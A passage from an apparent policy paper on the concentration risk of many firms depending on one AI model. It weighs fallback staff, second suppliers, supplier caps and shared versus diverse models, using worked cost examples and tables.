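Nagaraj and Lee conclude that institutions must limit their dependence on a shared model before anything goes wrong, partly because they assume that review comes too late. They also argue that companies will do too little on their own, because a company that protects itself from attack also protects others but gets no reward for protecting them. That is a reason for a legal requirement that applies when a firm relies on AI for an important service.

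One such requirement is a fallback that works without the model. Suppose a regulator required the insurer in the earlier example, which had only two clerks left, to be able to decide the most urgent fifth of its 10,000 daily claims by hand. It would need 20 clerks. At $250 each, they would cost $5,000 a day, compared with $500 for two clerks and $25,000 for the original 100.

On normal days, the 20 clerks could usefully check all 10,000 of the agent's decisions. They would also need to decide some claims without seeing the agent's answer, or they might lose the skill. In a 60-day failure, 480,000 less urgent claims would still pile up. The rule would protect the customers with the most urgent claims, but the insurer would still have a reason to keep using a faulty agent.

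A second supplier costs much less. It can take over when the first one stops, provided the two don't rely on the same cloud company. DORA already requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. But a plan that works for one firm may fail when every firm has to leave on the same day, as in the exercise with the 20 insurers.

The second supplier's model can also check the first one's decisions, although unrelated models often make the same mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly approves or rejects one claim in 500, or 20 of the 10,000 daily claims. If their errors were independent, comparing their decisions would reveal nearly all of the first model's mistakes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, both models would get the same six or so claims wrong, and the comparison would reveal the first model's other 14 mistakes. The second model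 would also make about 14 mistakes of its own, so staff would have about 28 disagreements a day to settle. If the second model cost the same as the first, it would add only $80 a day.

A second supplier is therefore worth having even if its errors partly overlap with the first one's. But the overlap could be much greater if both suppliers fine-tuned the same base model, so the rule should require firms to compare the models' errors before relying on a second supplier.

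A stricter option is to limit how many customers may depend on one supplier. An amendment to the UK cyber bill proposed such a cap for companies that manage other organisations' computer systems (Hansard, February sitting). In AI, ten suppliers could each stay under the cap while using the same base model. A cap on the base model could force some companies to use a worse one, and it would be hard to enforce for a model that anyone can download.

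### A few well-checked models or many different ones

Encouraging companies to use different models can make each model less safe, because testers have to divide their time. Suppose 1,000 firms can either share one model or split evenly among 20. Each model starts with 16 serious faults, and each fault eventually causes all the firms that use the model to fail on the same day. Regulators have 200 days for testing.

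As in the earlier example, a repair company can fix 50 firms a day, and a firm that has to wait loses $100,000 instead of $10,000. The table assumes that the 20 models have unrelated faults that occur on different days.

| How well testing works | Loss with one shared model | Loss with 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 days of testing halves a model's faults | $96 million | $139 million |
| Every 100 days of testing halves a model's faults | $382 million | $149 million |

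If testing works well, the shared model has one fault left after 200 days of testing, while each of the 20 models has about 14 left after ten days. The shared model then causes less total loss, even though its one fault hits every firm at once. If testing is half as effective, the shared model has four faults left, and four days on which all 1,000 firms fail cause more loss than many small failures.

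The better choice therefore depends on what kind of fault is most likely. Testers can find known weaknesses, such as bias against a group of applicants, so for these it makes sense to share one model and examine it thoroughly. They can't easily test for confusion about a medicine that does not exist yet, so using different models offers more protection there, though less if all 20 models share the same errors.

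Most firms in a sector could use a few thoroughly tested models while keeping a fallback for their most important decisions. An open-weight model may suit this approach, because any regulator or company can test it and share the results. But heavy use of a model isn't evidence that anyone has tested it well, so regulators would have to direct testing towards the models that most firms depend on.

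The table below rates how much each instrument could do about each mechanism. The ratings are judgements that assume competent enforcement.

| Instrument | Small harms that add up | Faults from a shared base model | Similar errors in unrelated models | Supplier outages | Delegation that is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on users, customers or tokens | some | some | little | little | little |
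| Supervision of critical suppliers | little | little | little | much | little |
| Origin records and flaw notices | little | much | little | little | little |
| Access limits and identifiers for agents | some | some | little | little | some |
| Pooled incident reports | much | much | some | little | little |
| Joint-failure exercises | little | some | some | much | much |
| Fallback staff | some | some | some | much | much |
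| A second supplier | some | much, if the base model differs | little | much, if the cloud company differs | little |
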